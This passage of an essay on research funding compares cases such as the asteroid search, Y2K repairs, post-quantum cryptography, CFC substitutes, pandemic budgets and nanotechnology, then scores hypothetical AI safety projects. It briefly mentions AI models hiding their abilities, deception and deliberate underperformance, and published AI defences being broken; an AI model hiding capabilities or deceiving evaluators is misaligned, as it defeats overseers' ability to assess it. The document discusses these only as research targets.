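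Progress in this case is unusually easy to measure. The table's figures for 2000 come from Morrison, those for early 2010 from the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), and those in the last row from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

| Date | Large asteroids found | Estimated number left | Yearly search budget at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | 410 | 490 | $3.5 million |
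| Early 2010 | about 800 | 140 | $4 million |
| August 2025 | 874 | 50 | $41 million |

Astronomers found 89 large asteroids in the year to June 2000, at a cost of about $40,000 each. Since 2010 they have found about five a year, although the budget has been around ten times larger for much of that time. Most of the newer money pays for finding smaller asteroids, so not all of it should be counted as the cost of finding large ones. But even with an unlimited budget, astronomers couldn't find more than the 50 or so large asteroids that remain.

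This returns curve is steeper than the logarithmic one. A telescope that covers the sky at a steady rate finds roughly a fixed share of the remaining asteroids each year, so the number of finds falls exponentially. In 2000, Alan Harris, one of Morrison's correspondents, used this reasoning to predict that astronomers would reach the 90% goal in about 2015, but he made an arithmetic error. With 550 asteroids left to find and 90 found in a year, the number left should fall by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 6.1 years, not every 8 as he wrote. With the right figure, the number left falls from 550 to 90 in 11 years, which puts the date in mid-2010, a few months before astronomers reached the goal. The match is partly luck, because Harris expected real progress to be slower than exponential. It did become slower after 2010, probably because many of the remaining asteroids have orbits that make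 them hard to see from the ground.

The search lowered the estimated risk by showing that the asteroids it found were harmless. The National Research Council concluded that none of the large objects known by 2010 would hit the Earth within the next century. Boslough and Harris (2014), in *Post-Chelyabinsk Risk Assessment for Near Earth Objects (NEOs)*, calculated that the search had cut the estimated risk from large asteroids more than tenfold. Since these had made up about 90% of the total impact risk, a tenfold cut would reduce the total to about 19% of its earlier level. Chapman (2004) expected the remaining risk to average about 150 deaths a year, and Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* cites a later estimate of fewer than 100.

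If astronomers had found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, $50 million would have paid only for detecting it. Deflecting it would have required more money, and NASA didn't test a way to deflect an asteroid until 2022.

NASA has made less progress on a second search target. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres by 2020. By April 2025 it had found about 45%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to meet the target, but funding constraints delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The telescope will then need 10 to 12 years, so NASA would meet the target around 2040, some twenty years late. An official target is therefore weak evidence about when funding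 will arrive.

The search budget rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, partly for reasons other than concern about impacts. The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* links the two biggest jumps to changes in NASA's plans for human spaceflight, which had come to include near-Earth asteroids. Someone who forecast the budget from the level of public worry about impacts would probably have missed both jumps.

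Early astronomers found few asteroids, and their skill in comparing photographs by eye soon became obsolete. But Spacewatch showed that electronic cameras and software could find asteroids, and the studies of the early 1990s provided a definite plan to discuss when the comet hit Jupiter. Waiting was also fairly safe. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large impact each year, the 25 years between the first search and NASA's commitment carried a risk of about 1 in 4,000. The same delay would be reckless for a danger with a 2% annual chance, because the risk over 25 years would be about 40%.

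### The year 2000 computer fault

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits, such as 65 for 1965. A program that did this might treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate someone's age or a loan payment. The programmers expected the fault to disappear as people replaced their computers and software, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. In effect, they thought later investment would make early work unnecessary. Many old programs and date formats instead outlasted the machines they were written for. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about the fault in print in 1971 and 1979, but few organisations acted.

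Serious spending on Y2K in the United States began around 1995. The US Commerce Department estimated the national cost in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*. Nextgov (1999) reported its estimate as about $100 billion for 1995 to 2001, while the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* reported it as $114 billion. On either total, more than half was spent in 1998 ($32 billion) and 1999 ($29 billion).

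Estimates of worldwide spending vary more. John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, put the total at $200 billion (Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999)), while Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* gives about $300 billion to $500 billion.

Companies also kept underestimating the cost. The Senate committee listed earlier and later estimates for ten large companies, and the combined total rose from about $2.0 billion to $3.5 billion, or 77%, using the midpoint of each range. AT&T's estimate tripled, from $300 million to $900 million. The committee also described a popular belief that someone would invent a quick fix just in time.

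#### Why late money could do the job

Despite the late start, few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000. The Senate committee titled its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000).

The nature of the task made a late effort feasible. A programmer had to find every two-digit year and put "19" or "20" in front of it. An article in The New York Review of Books described this as conceptually straightforward but huge and tedious, and identified limited time as the main obstacle to repairing programs. The work could also proceed in thousands of places at once, because a bank in Ohio didn't have to wait for an airline in France to finish. Each company had a reason to pay for repairs, since its own payroll would fail without them, and everyone knew the exact deadline.

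Some of the work was less straightforward. Manufacturers had built about 50 billion microchips into medical devices, factory controls and other equipment, and it was nearly impossible to know how many contained the fault. Organisations that exchanged data also had to test their systems together. Still, most of the work had roughly constant returns, meaning that each extra hour of work achieved about as much as the one before.

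#### Whether so much money was necessary

The economist John Quiggin (2005) judged in *The Y2K scare* that most of the spending on the Y2K bug had been unproductive or at least misdirected. He argues that in most cases organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke. Critics point to countries such as South Korea and Russia, which did much less to prepare and had hardly any more trouble.

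Defenders of the spending reply that these countries were a poor comparison. *Y2K aftermath* (CFO, 2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping with failures. That explanation is less convincing for Italy, a rich country that many people also accused of doing little. But countries that did little may have benefited from repairs that American software companies had already made, in which case their good fortune depended partly on others' spending.

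Quiggin's *Y2K* also gives evidence that doesn't depend on comparing countries. The consultancy Gartner had expected around 30% of failures to happen before 2000, as computers began handling future dates. If so, organisations that had done little to prepare should have had serious trouble during 1999. They didn't, which suggests that there were never going to be many serious failures. The argument depends on the accuracy of Gartner's estimate, but people could have made it in time to save some money.

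The market research company IDC reached a milder conclusion. According to Barton, a journalist at the New Zealand Herald, it estimated that exaggeration of the danger had cost $70 billion worldwide. That is between 14% and 35% of total spending, depending on the estimate of the total, so IDC's figure implies that most of the money was not wasted. The head of New Zealand's preparations rejected even IDC's estimate, for much the same reason as The CFO.

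Spending can also be sensible even if it proves unnecessary. A programme that costs $200 billion and removes a 5% chance of $4 trillion of damage is worth its cost on average, although 19 times out of 20 nothing would have gone wrong without it. But nobody seems to have shown that the chance was that high. Waiting for things to break was reasonable for a payroll program, which someone could repair in a day or two, but not for an air traffic control system.

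The two sides disagree about whether too much was spent, but they agree that the money was enough even though it came late, which is the important point for a funder deciding when to act.

Early work could have made the Y2K problem cheaper to fix. If programmers had agreed on four-digit years in 1975, there would have been much less faulty code to repair twenty years later. If that had cut a $200 billion total by a tenth, it would have saved $20 billion in the late 1990s. Money that earns 4% a year above inflation grows 2.7-fold in 25 years, so organisations could have spent up to about $7.5 billion on the change in 1975 and still saved money overall. Memory was much more expensive then, so we can't be sure that the change would have cost less than that. Either way, the change would only have saved money, since companies and governments met the deadline without it.

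### Post-quantum cryptography

Much of the encryption that protects online banking and messages relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time, such as finding the factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly. Nobody is known to have built such a machine. *Post-quantum cryptography* means codes that run on ordinary computers but that quantum computers shouldn't be able to break.

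The deadline for these codes falls well before the first powerful quantum computer arrives, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, the hospital needs five years to change its systems, and the computer arrives in 2040. The hospital must then be using the new codes by 2020, so someone must have chosen them by 2015.

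#### The early theory

Some of the theory was published before the threat was known. In 1978, sixteen years before Shor's discovery, Robert McEliece published a code that relied on the difficulty of correcting errors in a scrambled message. Few people adopted it because its keys were very long, but quantum computers don't appear to help much in breaking it.

Oded Regev, a computer scientist, introduced a more practical foundation in 2005. In his problem, called learning with errors, someone chooses a secret list of numbers *s* and publishes many results of the form:

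*b* = *a* · *s* + *e* (mod *q*)

Here *a* is a random list that everyone can see, *a* · *s* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and *e* is a small random error. "Mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *q*. Anyone with enough results could find *s* by ordinary algebra if there were no errors, but nobody knows a fast way to find it when the errors are included, even on a quantum computer. Regev linked the problem's difficulty to that of older problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians then spent years making the resulting codes small and fast enough for practical use.

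#### The competition and the codes that failed

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, opened a public competition in December 2016 (NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Cryptographers submitted 82 candidates (Quijano-Nguyen) and then spent several years attacking one another's work. In August 2024 NIST published the first three finished standards. Two of them rely on variants of Regev's problem, and Léo Ducas, a researcher at the Dutch mathematics institute CWI, helped to design both (CWI's *NIST standardizes quantum-safe cryptography methods*). In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup. HQC uses error-correcting codes, as McEliece's system does, so a breakthrough against lattices wouldn't necessarily break it.

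Some candidates survived several rounds of review before they failed. Rainbow, a digital signature method, was a finalist when Ward Beullens showed in early 2022 that he could recover a secret key in a weekend on a laptop. In July 2022, NIST kept an encryption method called SIKE under consideration for a further round. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. They used Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem, from a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew. The idea behind SIKE, which David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, had looked safe for eleven years.

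NIST was still short of alternatives for signatures. It asked for more designs in 2022 and received forty that it accepted for evaluation.

Most of the spending is still to come, because organisations have to replace their old encryption. In 2024 the White House estimated that this would cost the US government about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. A 2022 law had already ordered agencies to examine their encryption. It also made a further directive depend on NIST completing the standards (Schneider and Stimers, 2024, *What's Next for Federal Agencies and the Private Sector?*). NIST (2024) urged system administrators to start the change at once, because completing it takes time.

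#### Whether late money could have replaced the theory

Like repairing two-digit dates, installing the new codes is a large, tedious job that many people can do at once, so money that arrives late can still pay for it. But the codes have to be developed before anyone can install them.

The first standards came 19 years after Regev's paper. If mathematicians had started only when the competition opened and had needed the same time, the standards would have arrived in 2035. With more money they would presumably have worked faster, though it is hard to say by how much. The work had serial depth, meaning that its steps had to come in order. Someone had to find a promising problem before anyone could build a code on it, and others needed a finished code before they could try to break it.

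Money can speed up the checking considerably. The competition drew more experts to the candidates, and they found flaws in SIKE and Rainbow that a small community had missed for years. The theorem that broke SIKE had been available the whole time, so a well-funded search by people from several branches of mathematics might have found the connection in 2013. But checking still takes time, and cryptographers trust McEliece's idea largely because people have tried and failed to break it for more than four decades.

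The early theory was therefore probably worth far more than the small amount it cost, but fear of quantum computers motivated only some of it. McEliece's work came before Shor's, and mathematicians were interested in lattices for many other reasons. A forecaster in 1990 who counted only people working on the quantum threat would have found nobody and missed the useful work already under way.

### What made late money enough

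The three cases differ in ways that someone can check for a new problem before the money arrives.

| | Asteroid impacts | Year 2000 fault | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well defined was the problem? | Well defined once astronomers had a size limit and a target | Very well defined | The need was clear, but nobody knew which mathematical problems would resist attack |
| How much had to happen in sequence? | A little, since electronic detection had to come before a fast search | Very little | A great deal |
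| How much warning did people have? | 25 years from the first major search to NASA's commitment, with no known deadline | Decades, with an exact deadline | 22 years from Shor's discovery to the competition, with an unknown deadline |
| What did early work add? | Better tools and a plan | Little, though it could have cut the cost | The designs that later money tested and will install |

Of the three factors, warning time explains the least. The people responsible for old software had the most warning and mostly ignored it, but they still finished the repairs. Serial depth, the time needed for steps that must be done in order, explains more. Late funding was enough to fix the year 2000 problem because the remaining steps were short. It would have been a poor substitute for early theoretical work in cryptography, where some steps took years.

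Some AI safety work, such as running an established test on every new model, resembles the year 2000 repairs. A researcher who expects heavy investment can leave that work to others. Finding a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities looks more like cryptography, because researchers must first define the problem and then give others time to attack each proposed solution. Researchers have already got past more than 50 published AI defences, much as they broke SIKE. The early work may take longer than it did in cryptography, and more of it may turn out to be useless, because people still disagree about what would count as a safe AI system, whereas cryptographers can state exactly what it means to break a code.

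Well-known successes do not show how often large investment arrives. They are a biased sample, because people write histories of problems that attracted money and official attention. Suppose specialists had warned early about twenty risks and large sums had arrived for five. Someone who studied three of those five would see the money arrive every time, although the true rate was one in four. The sample should also include risks such as pandemics and nanotechnology, where spending followed a different course.

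It is also uncertain how successful these efforts were. Nobody knows how bad the year 2000 failures would have been without the repairs, and the new codes could still arrive too late to protect messages that spies have already recorded. These cases can help an assessor judge what late money could do for a particular project, but she needs other evidence to estimate the chance that the money will come.

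## Past risks on which investment stopped, failed to come or went elsewhere

Sometimes the expected money doesn't come. DuPont stopped looking for replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals within about a year of a US regulator proposing tighter rules. After Covid-19, Congress turned down most of the money the White House requested to prepare for future pandemics. The US government spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but almost none of it went to addressing the danger that had first alarmed people.

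### Why DuPont stopped looking for CFC substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health, and it began research on substitutes.

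In March 1978, American regulators banned nearly all use of CFCs as spray propellants, which had made up more than half of the country's CFC consumption, according to EPA (1993), a notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency. CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans, where a simple pump could often do the job, than in refrigerators and air conditioners, which needed a chemical that behaved much like a CFC.

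NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records two events that made wider rules on CFCs look likely. In November 1979 a National Academy of Sciences report put the eventual ozone loss at 16.5%, and in April 1980 the EPA announced that the United States intended to freeze CFC production at 1979 levels. Anyone forecasting DuPont's research budget that spring would have expected it to grow.

Instead, the company soon stopped paying for the work. The sums below come from Smith's (1998) study of the ethics of DuPont's strategy and Falkner's (2005) *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

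| Period | Prospect of regulation | DuPont's spending on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Regulators ban most aerosol uses | $3–4 million a year (Smith) or $70 million in total (Falkner) |
| Early 1980s | The EPA's wider proposal stalls | Nothing |
| Mid-1980s | The ozone hole leads to calls for deep cuts | $5 million |
| 1988 | Governments have signed the Montreal Protocol | Over $30 million |
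| 1989 | The Protocol takes effect | Over $45 million |

The two figures for the 1970s differ by a factor of about four, but both accounts describe a programme that lapsed and then came back.

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) explains the gap using Edward Parson's history of the period, which found that manufacturers ended their programmes around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) also cites price and the Reagan administration's lack of sympathy for wider rules. It adds that the scientific case had weakened, because Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the predicted ozone loss to 2–4%.

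Price isn't really a separate explanation from regulation, because a substitute that costs three times as much as CFCs can compete only once CFCs are illegal. DuPont similarly wrote in its 1986 position statement that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentive to bring substitutes into production, but that it could do so in about five years with the right incentives.

The science is harder to separate from the politics. The two Academy reports came out after the research had stopped, so they can't have caused the decision. But the industry was already disputing the theory. In October 1981 it told a UN committee that measurements showed slight increases in ozone (Chemical Manufacturers Association, *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory*, 1981). DuPont also kept funding atmospheric science, at an average of $1 million a year from 1972 to 1982. It had lost interest in developing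 chemicals that nobody was required to buy, but it still wanted to know whether CFCs were harmful.

The strongest evidence of harm to the ozone layer went unnoticed for years. In 1981, Antarctic research stations measured about 20% less ozone than usual, but none of their scientists published the results that year (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). British scientists announced the ozone hole in May 1985.

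In 1986, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would deplete ozone significantly. One of the company's managers thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. That September, DuPont announced its support for international limits. It had a commercial reason too, because CFCs earned little profit and substitutes were forecast to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. But the substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs, which were cheaper.

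### Whether company research followed regulation

DuPont revived its research on CFC substitutes in 1986 in response to rules it expected. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve CFC production by the late 1990s. DuPont spent large sums only after the signing. According to Smith, its spending on substitutes research didn't reach the share of sales that the company usually spent on research until 1988.

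Dugoua tested whether other companies and scientists behaved the same way. She counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes, and compared the counts with those for air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Before 1987 there were few patents on the substitutes, and the number wasn't growing. Afterwards it rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, or by 135% using a second method.

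Patents for the substitutes climbed gradually after the treaty was signed, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. Some people think companies had already discovered the substitutes and might have kept them secret until a ban made them valuable, but Dugoua argues that they would then have filed a burst of patents straight after the signing. She also doubts that consumer worry caused the increase, since patents rose about as much for substitutes that weren't used in consumer products.

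Her comparison can't fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of the science. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed the link between CFCs and ozone loss, and found that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere. That news would have encouraged research on CFC substitutes but not on the comparison chemicals, so it may explain some of the increase. Patents stayed flat for two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, which suggests that alarm alone wasn't enough to increase them, although two years is a short time to see an effect.

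Research also influenced regulation. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives began long before the treaty and made the treaty easier to agree on. Maxwell and Briscoe similarly think the case for a phase-out became much stronger once the industry had conceded it could develop substitutes within five years. DuPont could say this partly because its abandoned programme had identified several workable chemicals and published the findings in 1980.

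The claim that company research follows expected regulation holds up fairly well, especially for the expensive stages. The five-year gap probably also delayed the substitutes. In March 1988, company officials still thought that alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont had good commercial reasons not to build factories in 1982, but it could have spent those years on toxicity tests, which cost far less and had to be done first.

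But a forecaster who counted only DuPont's budget, or even all research on new chemicals, would have missed most of the solution. By 2017, only about 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to fluorinated substitutes of the general kind that DuPont developed. The rest had switched to other technologies, contained the chemicals better, or disappeared. Electronics firms, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, rather than waiting for a new solvent from DuPont.

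### Pandemic preparedness after Covid-19

After a pandemic killed millions of people, the White House asked for large sums to prepare for the next one. One might expect such a pandemic to end the neglect of a risk, if any event could.

| Date of request | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | $30 billion over four years | The package before Congress that autumn had only $10 billion, and the Senate never passed it |
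| September 2021 | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, starting with $15 billion | Congress had not acted on it by the following March |
| March 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years | Congress never approved it |

The first request was for vaccines, treatments, trained staff and emergency supplies (Common Dreams, 2021). Buntz (2021) describes the second, and The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* reports the cut to $10 billion. The third request, which the White House (2022) called historic, was the most detailed. Its funding for health agencies included $40 billion to develop and manufacture vaccines, treatments and tests, $28 billion for surveillance, laboratories and public health workers, and $12.1 billion for research (The Hill, *Biden proposes $81.7 billion in spending to prepare for future pandemics*).

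In the month of the third request, with the pandemic still under way, Congress dropped about $15 billion for Covid-19 vaccines, tests and treatments from a spending bill amid disputes about how to pay for it.

The administration published a national biodefence strategy in October 2022 but was still asking Congress for the $88 billion to carry it out (AONL, *Administration releases national biodefense strategy*, 2022). A later budget request was for only $20 billion, according to a summary by the College of American Pathologists.

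The March 2024 spending package contained much smaller sums. Axios (2024) lists $65 million more for the government agency that works with companies on vaccines and treatments, $15 million more for the national stockpile, and $10 million for medical supply chains. The total of $90 million is about 0.5% of one year's share of the $88.2 billion. The same package took back $4.3 billion of unspent Covid-19 money.

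The gap still existed in July 2026, when federal health agencies said they needed $53.5 billion over the next three fiscal years to prepare for pandemics and other emergencies, compared with $20 billion if funding stayed flat (CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*). The agency that works with vaccine companies wanted an average of $11 billion a year, six times its 2026 budget. These figures are the agencies' own estimates of their needs, and Congress has no obligation to fund them. A specialist in medical supply told CIDRAP that the agencies' document lacked a coherent plan, which would make it hard to set priorities if Congress approved only part of the money.

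Mistaking the 2022 request for money on its way would have caused a substantial error. Flat funding is about $6.7 billion a year, or $33 billion over five years. Adding the request would have raised the expected total to about $122 billion. With logarithmic returns, a forecaster would then have valued an extra dollar at little more than a quarter of its true worth. (This is rough, because it applies a 2026 baseline to earlier years and leaves out past spending and other countries.)

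### Whether general preparedness helps with the worst pandemics

In June 2023, in the discussion that Rockwell started, Carl Shulman used this case to caution people who thought publicity would end the neglect of AI safety. He wrote that one might have expected Covid-19 to end the neglect of the most catastrophic pandemics, but it hadn't. The administration had proposed measures very similar to those effective altruists recommended, but Congress had rejected them as a low priority, and engineered pandemics were still "off the radar".

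Vasco Grilo replied that even if Covid-19 hadn't led more people to work on pandemics that could threaten humanity's survival, it might have led more people to work on pandemics in general, and some of that work would help against the worst ones. He added that governments might also devote more resources to the next outbreak once it began. He said he didn't know how large these effects were compared with the effect of having more specialists.

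Shulman answered that specialists do whole categories of work that the rest of the world doesn't try, and that this work has its own returns curve.

They may both be right, depending on the project. Factories that can produce a new vaccine quickly would help whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory. Someone working on them should count perhaps $2 billion of the $6.7 billion annual general budget. The same budget does very little to stop someone from buying the DNA needed to build a dangerous virus, so a researcher who studies how to screen DNA orders might count $50 million or less. Both figures are guesses, but they differ by a factor of 40, so using one weight for all of biosecurity would badly mislead at least one of these researchers.

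Grilo's second point is harder to assess. Governments that remember Covid-19 may well spend more once another pandemic starts, but by then it is too late to prevent the release of the virus. The money can still pay for vaccines and hospital care.

### Nanotechnology and the National Nanotechnology Initiative

Congress funded nanotechnology generously. The word now covers almost any work with materials between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, but the engineer Eric Drexler popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) to describe hypothetical machines that could build objects molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He warned that such machines might escape and multiply until they had destroyed much of the living world, a scenario known as grey goo. He also feared that governments would use them as weapons or to control their own citizens.

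In January 2000, President Clinton proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative, with about $500 million for its first year. By 2006 the initiative was spending $1.3 billion a year, mostly on materials, electronics, medicine and scientific instruments. The agencies involved reported that $37.7 million of this, or 3%, went to research on risks to health, safety and the environment.

Even that figure was too high. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the 119 projects the agencies had counted. It found that 22 of them, which received about a fifth of the money, weren't primarily about the risks of nanotechnology. Many were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect other hazards. Without those 22 projects, the share falls to about 2.3%.

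Most of the remaining research concerned ordinary toxicology, such as the effects of tiny particles when workers inhale them or when they get into rivers. Drexler's worry received part of an official study instead of a research programme. A 2003 law required the National Research Council to examine whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture things, and whether self-replicating machines needed standards or guidelines. In its 2006 report, the council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems could do, and it recommended funding researchers who could test the ideas by experiment.

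Many scientists thought Drexler's worry deserved no more than this. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that a machine couldn't place atoms one at a time, because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. In 2004, however, he and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular factories wouldn't need machines that could survive and copy themselves in the wild. They considered deliberate misuse a greater danger than an accident.

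If Smalley was right, research on preventing grey goo would have been a waste of money at a time when factories were already exposing workers to nanoparticles. The low budget would then have been correct, and a researcher who saw it as an opportunity would have been mistaken. Smalley's chemical arguments are much better evidence that Drexler was wrong than the lack of funding, which was weak evidence. Companies and scientists wanted better chips, materials and medicines, so most of the money would probably have gone to those even if Drexler's fears had been sound.

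Someone who worried about self-replicating machines in 2000 and counted the whole initiative as work on the problem would have greatly overestimated how much work was being done. Almost none of the first year's $500 million went to it.

### Warning signs in a forecast

DuPont's spending depended on a rule that governments hadn't yet passed. When a forecast relies on such a rule, it is safer to calculate the value of extra research with and without it. Suppose AI companies would spend $2 billion on outside tests of their models before the deadline if a law required it, but only $100 million otherwise. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, expected spending is $670 million. With logarithmic returns, extra research is worth almost five times as much as that average implies, because it does the most good if the law fails and spending is low. Forecasters should also ask which companies would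 profit from the rule, since DuPont stopped opposing limits on CFCs when it saw a market for substitutes. They should allow time for the rule to take effect too, because patents on CFC substitutes didn't clearly increase until two years after governments signed the treaty.

Pandemics got plenty of attention after 2020 but little new money in the budget. A government can easily publish a strategy or request money, and even a large request may only show how far the people making it are from getting what they want. A forecaster should look for money that the legislature has approved, then check how much the agency spent and whether anyone took back the rest. The same check is sensible for companies, since OpenAI broke its promise of computing power.

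Nanotechnology shows that funding for a field can grow while little of it goes to the problem that first caused concern. The Government Accountability Office's method is a good way to detect this, and one person can use it on a small scale. Suppose a government announces $300 million for AI safety, and a researcher reads 30 randomly chosen project descriptions and finds that 3 concern her problem. If the projects are of similar size, her best estimate is that $30 million will go to it. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $6 million to $80 million, but even $80 million is far less than the amount announced.

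Like the well-known successes, these cases are a biased sample, so they don't show how often expected money fails to arrive. The ozone case isn't clearly a failure, since the money eventually came. A forecaster in 1984 would have seen no sign of a coming rule and no spending by DuPont on substitutes, yet by 1993 the company had invested more than $500 million in them. Warning signs are therefore a reason to lower the probability of heavy investment, but not to zero. They are also a reason to publish early results in a form others can use later, as DuPont did in 1980.

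## A worked assessment of three research projects

Suppose a funder can support one of three AI safety projects, each costing $1 million. Project A would make commercial models follow instructions more reliably. Project B would build tests for deception by AI models and have people outside the AI companies run them. Project C would develop mathematical theory about how very capable AI systems might reason, which few funders support. Solving any of the three problems would do the same amount of good. The inputs below are illustrative, so the scores are not verdicts on real projects.

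The funder calculates the value of a unit of work as:

average of 1/*r* × share of the work that others don't displace or repeat

Here *r* is the total expected investment in billions of dollars. Others displace work if they cut their spending in response to hers, and AI systems repeat work if they produce the same result before the deadline.

### The three calculations

The funder expects others, mainly companies with customers to satisfy, to spend $20 billion on A and to cut back by 80 cents for each dollar she adds:

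- 1/20 × 0.2 = 0.01

For B, she doesn't know whether governments will require outside tests. She thinks others are equally likely to spend $0.5 billion or $5 billion, and expects them to cut back by 30 cents per dollar:

- (1/0.5 + 1/5) ÷ 2 × 0.7 = 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77

She expects others to spend only $0.2 billion on C and not to cut back at all, but gives AI systems a 90% chance of repeating the theory in time:

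- 1/0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5

B scores highest, C scores about two thirds as much, and A scores far lower. The difference in 1/*r* alone would make B 22 times as valuable as A, and the difference in displacement multiplies that by 3.5.

The scores only rank the projects. To convert them into dollar benefits, the funder needs the range of possible difficulties. If she uses the earlier range of $10 million to $1 trillion for all three problems, and failure at any of them would cost the world $10 trillion, her $1 million has an expected benefit of about $8.7 million in A, $670 million in B and $430 million in C. Even A is worth much more than it costs. Using the same range for all three is fairly harmless, because a range spanning twice as many orders of magnitude would only halve the benefit.

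### Finding better inputs

To estimate *r* for a real project, a funder can start with a survey of who works on what. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by Arb Research, divides the field into dozens of research programmes. The closest to A is adjusting models so that they give better answers. The survey estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do this work and that most of the industry funds it. Assuming each person costs $1 million a year, the work would cost at least $500 million a year. If that grew by 60% a year, cumulative spending would pass $20 billion in the seventh year.

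A count of publications would have been misleading. The survey lists 18 publications for that programme but 29 for tests of deception, scheming and deliberate underperformance, perhaps because company teams publish little of what they do. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. A reader found that three of the listed titles seemed invented, although the links were correct, so it is worth opening the papers before relying on the list.

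Charity evaluators already estimate displacement. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) does this for a programme that gives children medicine to prevent malaria. GiveWell thought there was a 20% chance that one of two large malaria funders would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell didn't, and a 65% chance in Togo. It also estimated that the other funder's money would do about 14% as much good if spent elsewhere. Displacement therefore removes 17% of a grant's value in Sokoto (0.2 × 0.86) and 56% in Togo (0.65 × 0.86).

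GiveWell rated the programme in Sokoto at around 30 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, and the programme in Togo at 11 times. Displacement explains a factor of 1.9 out of this 2.7-fold difference.

A reader asked whether GiveWell had made up these probabilities. A staff member agreed that they were subjective guesses, but said that GiveWell had occasionally checked whether programmes it turned down got funding elsewhere. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives an example from the Against Malaria Foundation, which considered funding some mosquito net distributions but didn't, and other funders then paid for them.

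The funder of B could check her own past decisions in the same way. If 3 of 10 similar proposals she rejected went ahead with other people's money, 30% is a reasonable estimate of displacement. With only ten cases, though, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. B's score would then be between 1.0 and 0.4, and at the lower end it would fall below C's.

### Changing the inputs

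The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last row uses a different scale, so its scores can only be compared with each other.

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | **0.77** | 0.5 |
| The chance that AI systems repeat C falls to 50% | 0.01 | 0.77 | **2.5** |
| The chance that AI systems repeat C rises to 99% | 0.01 | **0.77** | 0.05 |
| Others will certainly spend $5 billion on B | 0.01 | 0.14 | **0.5** |
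| Others will spend $1 billion on C | 0.01 | **0.77** | 0.1 |
| The money displaced from A does just as much good elsewhere | 0.05 | **0.77** | 0.5 |
| Returns follow a square-root curve | 0.045 | **0.65** | 0.22 |

If the chance of repetition falls to 50%, C scores 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and leads by a wide margin. But C overtakes B as soon as the chance drops below about 85%. A fall from 90% to 85% raises the chance that AI systems won't repeat the work from 10% to 15%, which raises C's score by half. Nobody can forecast the abilities of AI systems that precisely, so the funder shouldn't put much weight on B's lead over C.

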